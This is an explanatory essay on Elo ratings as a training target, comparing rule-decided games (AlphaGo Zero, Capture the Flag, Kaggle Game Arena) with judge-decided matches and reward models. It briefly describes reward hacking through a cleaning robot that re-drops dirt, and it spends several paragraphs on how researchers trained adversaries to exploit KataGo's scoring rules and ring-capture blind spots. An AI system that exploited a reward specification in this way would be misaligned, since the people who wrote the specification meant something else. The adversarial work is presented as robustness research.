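# Does Elo remove the need for a reward function? Matches decided by rules and matches decided by judges

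## What does an Elo rating compute, and why would anyone optimise it?

An Elo rating is a numerical estimate of a competitor's strength relative to others who play the same game. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, began work on the system in 1959 as chairman of a committee reviewing the United States Chess Federation's ratings. The federation has used it since 1960, and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), Elo called it a universal system for any activity in which two individuals or teams compete against each other.

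Researchers in artificial intelligence use Elo ratings to compare programs that play Go, chatbots, single answers to a question, and prompts, which are the written instructions that people give to a language model. Much of this work uses the ratings only to rank the competitors. Some researchers also optimise the ratings by training or selecting systems to raise them, so that they don't have to define another score first.

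### The formula

Each match has two steps, a prediction and a correction. Let R be a competitor's rating before the match and Q the opponent's. The expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

E is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. The 400 only sets the size of a point, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo first based his predictions on the normal distribution. The formula above gives nearly the same numbers and is the one AI papers usually print. It follows the Bradley-Terry model from statistics, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths.

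After the match comes the correction:

R' = R + K(S − E)

R' is the new rating. S is the actual score, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating, so a high K gives more weight to recent matches. When Elo wrote his book, FIDE used 10 and the American federation used 32. The regulations of FIDE (2023), in force since March 2024, set K at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

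Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, and K is 32. The exponent is (1400 − 1600)/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76, and the weaker player's is 0.24. If the stronger player wins, she gains 32 × 0.24, about 7.7 points, and moves to 1607.7, while her opponent drops to 1392.3. If she loses the match, she loses 32 × 0.76, about 24.3 points, and falls to 1575.7, while her opponent climbs to 1424.3.

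Ratings settle because the upset moves about three times as many points as the expected win. A favourite who beats this opponent 76 times in 100 gains 7.7 points 76 times and loses 24.3 points 24 times, so her rating stays roughly the same. If she wins more often than that, she climbs until her predicted score matches her results. A settled rating therefore summarises past results and also predicts future ones, which in chess it does rather well. Elo compared expected with actual scores at the U.S. Opens of 1973 to 1975 and found 68.7% of the deviations within one standard deviation, while his theory predicted 68.2%.

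### The pool, and where the result comes from

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, so someone has to choose where the scale sits. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because chess players were used to it. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a project that trains agents for the video game StarCraft II, fixes the rating of one reference opponent, "very hard", at 1000. A rating has meaning only relative to its pool, the set of competitors who play each other. Slides from a chess seminar at the University at Buffalo give an example from American football. The ratings of NFL teams started at 1500, so the Buffalo Bills' rating of 1704 can't be compared with a chess player's.

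When both sides have the same K, the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. If every member of a fixed pool improves at the same pace, nobody's rating moves. Elo worried about a related effect he called deflation. Players tend to enter a pool weak and leave it stronger, taking points with them, so the ratings of people whose play has not changed drift downwards. Federations have to feed points back in to prevent this. By itself, a high rating indicates only that a competitor is better than the rest of the pool, not how good the pool is.

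While serving a life sentence in Virginia, Claude Bloodgood played rated games against fellow inmates, many of whom he had taught. By 1997 his rating was 2759, the second highest in the United States. Critics accused him of arranging for prisoners to lose on purpose. He denied it and said he had warned the federation about closed pools of players. The formula would give 2759 in either case because it doesn't account for why a player lost.

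It does so because S, the match result, comes from outside the calculation. K is a constant and E follows from the old ratings, so S is the only new information, and no step checks whether the winner deserved to win. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which uses Elo to breed better prompts, shows this in its pseudocode. The update routine takes two prompts, the constant K and a variable named "winner", and it computes new ratings whatever value that variable holds.

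In chess, people carry out checks before ratings are calculated. Under FIDE rules, the chief arbiter of a tournament submits a report, a national rating officer confirms that the event followed the regulations, and fair-play rules can keep a game out of the ratings. Elo wrote that the quality of ratings varies with the quality of the data.

S can be decided by rules or by judges, and Elo's update rule accepts both kinds of result. Checkmate is a rule-given result, which a computer can determine without anyone's opinion. A boxing match that goes to the scorecards has a judged result, which exists only because someone declared one side better. In AI, the judge is the person, crowd or language model that declares the winner. Elo thought that nobody could objectively measure performance in a single chess game. A panel of experts might grade each move "as is done in boxing and gymnastics", but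 he preferred to infer strength from many wins, draws and losses. Yet he also described the opinion poll as the most common rating system.

### Reward functions, reward models and fitness functions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to high scores. The reward function is the rule that supplies the score. It assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in situation s (R here is not a rating), and the program learns to maximise the sum of those numbers over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Such a rule is hard to write. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up can earn more by dropping the dirt and picking it up again. Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, give this kind of exploitable flaw as their first objection to hand-made rewards. They add that the designers'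 expertise can limit what the program learns, and that a large task needs a team of experts, who cost money and have to agree. Even a correct reward may come too rarely to teach much. In Go, for example, the program receives its reward only at the end of a game of some 200 decisions.

A reward model replaces the written rule with a learned one. People pick the better of two answers or two recorded behaviours, and a neural network learns from those choices to usually give the preferred one a higher score. In the standard form that Ju and colleagues describe, if the network gives total scores a and b to behaviours A and B, the predicted chance that an expert prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). A lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the finished network serves as the reward function. This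 means people only have to recognise quality, not define it. But experts make mistakes, which can destabilise training. They also tend to judge a whole run of behaviour, while most learning algorithms work best with a score for each step. The network's scores are also guesses when a behaviour is unlike anything in its training data.

Evolutionary methods need a score, called a fitness function, to decide which candidates survive. They keep a population of candidates, drop the weak ones, and make new ones by combining and altering the survivors. If a prompt is meant to solve arithmetic problems, the score can be the share of correct answers, but it is hard to say what the score would be for a prompt meant to produce a letter of condolence. Nair and colleagues criticise earlier evolutionary work on prompts for depending on well-defined fitness functions, which are often unavailable for subjective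 tasks, take much manual work to craft, and may be out of reach for very complex tasks.

### The appeal of a rating

Elo ratings can be calculated from just the winner of each match. Ju and colleagues support this approach with an argument from economics, where Hicks and Allen proposed in 1934 that consumers rank goods without measuring how much each one is worth to them. Chess is similar, in that even a professional struggles to put a number on a position in the middle of a game, but a beginner can see who won at the end. So Ju and colleagues treat each recorded run of a game-playing agent as a "player", compare runs in pairs, and train the agent on the resulting ratings. On four Atari games, with runs of up to 5,000 steps, they report that their method learned faster and ended up playing better than the methods they compared it with.

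Their "expert", though, was a fixed rule. In Pong, the run with the better score won the comparison, and the longer run won certain ties. The experiments are decent evidence that a rating can carry a training signal, but they provide little evidence about how well it would carry one that came from human opinion.

The second attraction is that a rating is a single number, which an optimiser can sort by or try to raise. A hundred candidates make 4,950 possible pairings, and few projects can run them all. Elo works from an incomplete record of results, and because it accounts for the strength of each opponent, it can rank candidates who have never met.

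In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models argue for competing answers before a judge who does not know which is right. The researchers ultimately want the judge to be accurate, but they recommend optimising the debaters' Elo ratings, partly because Elo is "an unsupervised metric", meaning it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. They calculate it from debates in which each debater argues both sides, so the top-rated debater is the most persuasive one for correct and incorrect answers alike.

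A fixed test also saturates, meaning that it can hardly tell the best systems apart once they come close to the maximum score. Opponents can keep improving, so matches can keep getting harder. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives this as a reason for the Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play strategic games against each other. Google also wrote, in the text reposted as AI Singapore's *Kaggle Game Arena evaluates AI models through games* (2025), that tests with human judges solve the problems of saturation and memorised answers but create new difficulties.

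The advantage holds only while the pool includes opponents strong enough to challenge the agent. If an agent beats every member of a fixed pool every time, no finite rating fits its record. *AlphaStar Unplugged* describes the metric as saturated in that case, and the remedy is to add stronger opponents. The problem is milder with the step-by-step update. At K = 32, an agent rated 800 points above its opponent gains about 0.3 of a point per win, and its rating keeps rising as long as it keeps winning.

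These attractions apply to both chess engines and condolence letters, but the rating may replace different things in each case. The claim to be tested has two parts. Optimising an Elo rating removes the need to write or train a reward function when the rules of the match fix the result, as in chess or Go. When a person or a language model picks the winner, that judge acts as a reward model, and its errors carry over into the rating.

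Nair and colleagues hold the opposite view of judged matches. In their system, a language model debates the merits of two answers and then declares a winner. They describe the use of Elo as "bypassing the need for a manually crafted or learned fitness function or reward model". They argue that nobody writes down a metric or trains a separate network to imitate one, and that the ratings Elo computes from the verdicts are enough to choose which prompts survive.

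## What does a game give the designer that other tasks do not?

A game's rules determine who won, so a learning system can play millions of matches and get a correct result after each one without anyone watching. Several of the best-known AI programs of the past decade learned this way. They are the main evidence for the part of the claim about matches decided by rules.

### Learning from the final result

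In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started with random moves and knew only the rules. It improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a board position. It outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which estimates who will win.
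2. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore and how good they look. Each search runs 1,600 simulations and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way.
3. When the game ends, the program counts the score under the rules. Each position gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
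4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.

The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The sum runs over the possible moves. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those of the search. Apart from the rules, z is the only outside information about what counts as good play. Capturing stones earns nothing by itself, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

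AlphaGo Zero can learn from a reward that comes only at the end of the game because its search gives the network something to learn from at every move, and because it can play games quickly. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. DeepMind (2017) reports that a new run was stronger after 40 days than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

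Match results also determined which network played the training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The researchers chose this margin "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Between equally strong networks, the win rate over 400 games has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a network that was no better would pass only about 2% of the time. A 55% win rate is an Elo lead of about 35 points, so the test amounts to selecting on an Elo difference, although the researchers used their published ratings only to report progress.

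Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the test in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, keeps a single network, updates it continually and always plays against the latest version. It beat a copy of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40, so the test was not essential to strong play. AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where games can be drawn, so z could be −1, 0 or +1. AlphaGo Zero had maximised the probability of winning, while AlphaZero maximised the expected result. In 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

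### Match results that select a reward function

In some games, agents do not learn from the final result alone. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams have five minutes to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions in that time and sees only the pixels on its own screen. Agents rewarded only for winning did not learn.

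Quake also awards points during play, for instance for picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Agents rewarded with these points did learn, but they levelled off below strong human players. The researchers therefore let the rewards evolve. They trained 30 agents at once and gave each its own table, with one reward value for each of 13 kinds of event. In an inner loop, each agent learned to maximise its own reward. An outer loop changed the tables according to who won.

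The outer loop used Elo ratings to estimate the chance that a team of copies of one agent would beat a team of copies of another. A team's rating was the sum of its members' ratings, so with two players a side, any gap between the agents counted double. If the better agent's estimated chance of winning reached 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 points between the two agents, the other agent copied its network, reward table and learning settings. The process then altered some of the inherited numbers by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before the next change.

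Over 450,000 games, the agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and then shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other side score both doubled. On maps that neither side had seen, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans.

This is a clear case of optimising an Elo rating on rule-given results. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that it removed the need for manual reward shaping (setting intermediate rewards by hand). That is correct, but each agent still had a reward function, and the people who made the game defined its 13 events. The ratings determined how much each event counted. Nobody had to know in advance whether picking up a flag was worth more than tagging an opponent, because the reward tables that led to wins survived.

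### Language models in Kaggle's Game Arena

DeepMind's programs specialised in the games they played. Since August 2025, Kaggle's Game Arena has used games to compare general-purpose language models. Eight played in the first chess event, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. According to the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, the models received only text input, with "no tools, no move validation", and each pair played more than 40 matches to produce an "Elo-like ranking". o3 won a separate exhibition tournament.

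Google had planned over a hundred matches between every pair of models for the leaderboard. Playing that many matches reduces the effect of luck, whereas a few lucky results can decide a knockout tournament. Between two equal players who never draw, the win rate has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points over 40 matches and 5 over 100.

In early 2026 the arena added poker and Werewolf. Google's AI team reported on DEV Community, a site for programmers, that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Elo ratings in chess. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* put them at the top of the other rankings too. Google came first on a platform it helps run, but anyone with the record of moves can replay a chess game and confirm the checkmate, so in chess the only concern is Google's choice of games and settings. If a Google model had judged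 the matches, there would also be reason to distrust the ranking itself.

Werewolf is played entirely through conversation, but rules still decide the result. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the group talks and votes on whom to eliminate. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes models that notice when a player's votes contradict their claims. The players' opinions of each other matter a great deal, but they enter the game as moves, and the rules determine which side has won once the votes are in.

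An announcement quoted in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* described the arena as "an objective & evergreen benchmark". The winner of each match is objective once someone has fixed the rules. It is less clear whether the rating measures skill objectively, or whether skill at winning is what the designer wants.

### What the rules leave to the designer

AlphaGo Zero has a reward function, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It can be that short because the rules of Go define a win. The designer uses a specification that players have tested and corrected over a long time. Those rules still contain choices that affect what a program learns.

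One choice in Go is komi, the extra points that White receives for moving second. AlphaGo Zero's evaluation games used a komi of 7.5. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, White wins by half a point with that komi, but Black would win by half a point with a komi of 6.5.

In chess, someone has to decide what a draw is worth. Suppose a cautious plan leads to a win 30% of the time, a draw 60% and a loss 10%, while a risky plan leads to a win 50% of the time, a draw 10% and a loss 40%. With AlphaZero's values of +1, 0 and −1, the cautious plan is worth 0.2 and the risky one 0.1. Football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw. Under that scoring, the cautious plan is worth 1.5 points and the risky one 1.6, so the same program would learn to prefer the risky plan.

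Limits on game length and thinking time matter too. AlphaGo Zero's training games ended after at most 722 moves, and AlphaZero's chess and shogi games counted as draws if they ran too long. Thinking time affects ratings even more. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but its network was rated only 3,055 when it chose moves without searching. The Game Arena's "no move validation" condition is a similar choice, which makes a model's rating reflect how well it keeps track of legal moves as well as how well it plays chess.

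Rules written for people can also leave gaps. Human Go players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them. A computer needs more exact rules, so AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, used the same rules. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that exploited them. It placed a few stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo passed when it appeared to have won, and the opponent passed too, which ended the game. Because of the stray stones, KataGo got no points for most of its territory.

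This opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Human players would normally have removed the stray stones and declared KataGo the winner. But KataGo's settings specified the Tromp-Taylor rules, so the results were correct. As with the cleaning robot's reward, the specification was exact but differed from what people meant. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the opponent lost its next 1,000 games.

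### The opponents missing from KataGo's pool

For their second attack, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary, a program meant only to beat one particular opponent, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring, a method that doesn't depend on a quirk of scoring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

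KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost never won, but researchers trained new ones that beat KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried a more thorough defence of their own, training KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. In the table below, search is the number of simulations that KataGo ran before each move. About 64 were enough for the December 2023 version to play at a superhuman level.

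| Version of KataGo | Defence | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of this training | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | More of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
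| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows come from several adversaries, so they don't form a single trend. The adversary with the 91% used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. All the others captured rings. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions in which it is weak.

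The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play. Elo uses one number per player to predict every pairing, and no set of numbers fits these results. To win 97% of its games against KataGo, an adversary would need a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's. The amateurs who beat the adversary would need a higher rating still, which would place them far above a program that beats professionals.

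The rules identified the winner correctly in all of these games. KataGo's rating describes only its results within a pool that had no such adversary, not its strength against all possible opponents. The adversary is an even clearer example, because its training used only correct results to raise its win rate against one opponent, and produced a player that can beat KataGo and not much else.

DeepMind's researchers had dealt with milder forms of the problem. When they calculated ratings for AlphaGo Zero, they included earlier versions' matches against human professionals, because "self-play bias" would otherwise have inflated the ratings. In Capture the Flag, two professional games testers practised against a pair of agents on one fixed map. After six hours they had worked out the agents' favourite routes and could win consistently by avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won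 only 25% of games.

A natural remedy is to train against a wider pool of opponents, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. In this method, called league training, an agent plays against a population that includes opponents trained specifically to beat it. Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though they need more computing power. The nine-round defence gives some reason for caution. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a newly trained one beat it 81% of the time after using less than 5% as much computing power.

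More search made KataGo harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training against adversaries might make attacks take too much computation to be practical. Ordinary opponents also can't practise against a frozen copy of a program for months. But a Go expert on their team learned the ring attack from game records alone and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. A rating can therefore predict results well for years and then fail once people learn a new way to play.

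### What the designer is spared

A match result is the right target only if the designer wants a system that wins. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to imitate human players. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves, compared with 49% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after AlphaGo Zero had trained for a day. Someone who wants a practice partner that plays like a person might prefer the weaker program. The Capture the Flag agents resembled human players most after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through their training. A designer who wants an opponent that people enjoy playing against has to ask people or find some other measure, because the score does not show whether they enjoyed the game.

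The rules of a game determine who won, so nobody has to estimate it. The designer of a game-playing system still has to choose the rules and the opponents, and decide whether winning is the right aim.

AlphaGo Zero's value v is an estimate of the winner produced by a trained network, but it mostly just guides the search and the learning, and training keeps correcting it against real results. The one exception was resignation. To save computing time, the program resigned games when it estimated that they were clearly lost, so in those games its estimate decided the result. The researchers switched resignation off in 10% of the training games and played them to the end to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won. They kept that figure below 5%. They could measure the error because the rules would produce the true result of any game they chose to finish. A judge's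 preference for one letter of condolence over another can't be checked this way, because there are no rules that would produce a true result.

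## Is an Elo rating from judged matches the same thing as a reward model?

When a judge picks the winners, an Elo rating and a reward model's score both estimate how consistently that judge prefers one thing to another. Both use the Bradley-Terry model, and the Elo update and the reward model's training follow from the same formula. But an Elo rating describes a competitor's record over many tasks, while a reward describes one answer, and the two can put different competitors ahead from the same verdicts.

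The model is older than both uses. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a version in 1929 for calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, and researchers have since applied it to sports teams, consumer products and dominance among animals.

### From Bradley-Terry to Elo

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a positive strength p_i. The chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength, p_i / (p_i + p_j), so a competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as a power of e, p_i = e^(a_i), turns this into a formula about differences:

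P(i beats j) = e^(a_i) / (e^(a_i) + e^(a_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_i − a_j))) = sigmoid(a_i − a_j)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when z is 0, flattening out towards 0 as z falls and towards 1 as z rises.

Elo's expected score has the same form, with powers of 10 and a divisor of 400. Since 10 = e^(ln 10), and ln 10 is about 2.303,

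1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln 10/400)(R − Q)))

This equals the Bradley-Terry formula if

R = (400/ln 10) a ≈ 173.7a

Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry scores therefore differ only in their units, as feet and metres do.

| Lead in a | Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 4 | 695 | 98% |

In chess, the randomness in the formula comes from the players, who perform better on some days than on others. Written answers don't change between matches, so any variation in their results must come from the judges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which the formula holds for judged answers. The assumptions are that each answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator (a person who judges answers for a data set) adds a personal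 error to each value and picks the answer with the higher total, and that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. The chance that a random annotator prefers one answer to another is then exactly the sigmoid of the first answer's true value minus the second's. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different model, close to the one Elo first used. Errors that centre on zero cancel out over many annotators, but a preference that most annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, ends up in the fitted scores.

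### An Elo update is a gradient step

Someone who has the results but doesn't know the strengths can look for the values of a that make those results most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. For one match, with E as the predicted chance that i wins and S as i's actual score, the log-likelihood is

L = S log E + (1 − S) log(1 − E)

where log is the natural logarithm. If i wins, L is just log E, which is higher the closer E was to 1.

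To improve the fit, one needs to know how L changes when a_i rises. As a_i rises, E rises at the rate E(1 − E), so

dL/da_i = S(1 − E) − (1 − S)E = S − E

The derivative for the opponent's a_j has the same size and the opposite sign. Gradient ascent moves each number a short way in the direction that raises L. With a step size of η, the update is

a_i' = a_i + η(S − E)

Multiplying both sides by 173.7 converts this to Elo points:

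R' = R + 173.7η(S − E)

This is Elo's correction with K = 173.7η. A K of 32 corresponds to an η of about 0.184, and FIDE's K of 10 for its strongest players corresponds to about 0.058. When the player rated 1600 beat the one rated 1400 and gained 7.7 points, her value of a rose by 0.184 × 0.24, or about 0.044.

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents Elo as gradient ascent that uses one match at a time. In *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017), K is the learning rate of a gradient update, and an analyst can tune it by testing predictions on held-out matches. Elo himself didn't derive his rule as a gradient update. The equivalence holds for the version with the sigmoid, but his original version used the normal distribution. According to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), that version was not a gradient step because it lacked a factor that depends on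 the rating difference.

### The reward model's loss

A reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. For each recorded comparison, training reduces the loss

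−log sigmoid(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The sigmoid here is the Bradley-Terry probability that the winner wins, so the loss is −L for a match with S = 1, and reducing the loss is the same as raising the likelihood. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below.

The difference lies in where the scores come from. Elo keeps a table with one entry per competitor, and each match changes two entries. A reward model computes every score from the same set of network weights. After one comparison, a gradient step changes those weights by

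η(1 − E)(∇r(x, winner) − ∇r(x, loser))

E is the chance the model gave to the actual result, and ∇r is the direction of weight change that raises an answer's score fastest. The factor 1 − E is Elo's S − E for a winner, so surprising verdicts cause larger changes, as they do in Elo. If a table of scores replaces the network, ∇r is 1 for the answer's own entry and 0 for the others. The formula then adds η(1 − E) to the winner's entry and subtracts it from the loser's, which is Elo's update.

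Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same model without a separate network. It trains the language model directly on recorded comparisons and calculates the reward from the model's own probabilities. Stanford gives the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the preferred answer's probability relative to the reference model and halved the rejected one's, the rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted chance that the judge chooses the preferred answer is 53%. The original paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model*. The method trains no reward model in the ordinary sense, but a judge still has to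 choose between the answers in every pair, and those choices determine what the language model learns. Nair and colleagues are right that their prompt tournament involves no separate network, but direct preference optimisation shows that a system can learn from a judge in the same way without one.

### What the scores take from the judge

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B many times and prefers A in 70% of the comparisons. If a model predicts that A wins with probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). The loss is 0.76 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. The best fit therefore gives A a lead of log(0.7/0.3), which is 0.85 in log-odds or 147 Elo points. A second judge who prefers A only 40% of the time gives B a lead of 0.41, or 70 points. More data won't make the two results agree, because each is already the correct estimate for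 its own judge.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general version in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For any set of comparisons, the average loss equals a constant plus the average gap, across pairs, between how often the data favour one answer and how often the model predicts they will. They measure the gap by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. The formula has no term for whether the preferred answer was true, useful or well written.

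If some set of scores reproduces all of the judge's preference rates, training with enough data and a flexible enough network will find it. Sometimes no set of scores can do this, for instance when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the judge's rates, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

Developers can produce verdicts without anyone comparing the answers, by taking every preferred answer from a good source, such as a strong language model, and every rejected answer from a bad one. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two answers are drawn independently for each prompt, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. The correct score for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. A reward model trained this way learns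 to tell the two sources apart, and the developer acts as the judge by deciding which source is good.

The starting ratings, the match schedule and the design of the network also affect the numbers, but the verdicts are the only evidence of which competitor is better. A rating doesn't preserve all of that evidence. In a batch fit, which uses all the results at once, the best ratings make each competitor's predicted total score equal its actual total, so that S − E sums to zero. Two judges could therefore disagree about many individual matches and still produce identical ratings, if they gave every competitor the same total from the same schedule.

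Ratings can also accurately predict the choices of a bad judge. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that, with Elo's running updates, the predicted win rate of every player who appears often enough will be right on average, as long as the ratings stay bounded or grow slowly. This is true even if an adversary chooses the results, so it would hold for a judge who deliberately picked the worse answer each time. Elo found that expected and actual scores at the U.S. Opens agreed closely, which was evidence that his ratings measured chess strength, because strength in chess is the ability to win games. The same agreement in a judged tournament would show only that the ratings measure what the judge prefers.

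In practice, the Bradley-Terry model is an approximation for both games and opinions. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested it on eight data sets. Most came from games and sports such as chess, Go, tennis and Scrabble, and one came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The basic test fitted ratings to half of the matches and checked whether adding those ratings as extra information improved the model's fit to the other half, which it shouldn't if the model is correct. The test rejected the model on all eight data sets, although for the Arena votes it did so only with a different kind of extra information, after the first version found no violation.

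Elo still predicted the Arena votes about as well as more complicated systems did. Its average loss over 1.5 million votes was 0.6607, against 0.6611 for a system that gives each competitor several numbers and 0.6619 for one that tracks every pair separately. Guessing 50% every time would score 0.6931, so none of these systems predicts a single vote much better than guessing. Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's robustness to its being a gradient method. With suitable step sizes, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight, even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

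### Unseen answers, match order and missing zero points

An Elo table has no entry for an answer that has never been in a match. This matters little for ranking chatbots. Sun and colleagues describe Arena data with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. Reward models learn from far fewer comparisons per answer, often only one. If Elo rated those answers with K = 32 and equal starting ratings, every winner would gain 16 points and every loser would lose 16. The table would contain only two ratings, and a new answer would get the starting rating.

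A network does better because all its scores depend on the same weights, so a verdict on one answer also changes the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting a new sports team's strength from its players or its funding. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons, a network's scores approach the true rewards up to a constant. With limited data, though, the network can be wrong about an answer that the judge would have assessed correctly. A rating based on an answer's own matches avoids this kind of error, but it still reflects the judge's errors and the luck of the matches played. It also requires verdicts on each new answer.

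Elo's running updates also depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and win one match each, with K = 32. If A wins the first match, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. B's win then counts as a small upset, and A finishes at 1498.5 and B at 1501.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed. A batch fit rates them equally in both cases. Giving recent matches more weight is useful in chess, where players improve and decline, but the quality of a fixed prompt or answer doesn't change between matches.

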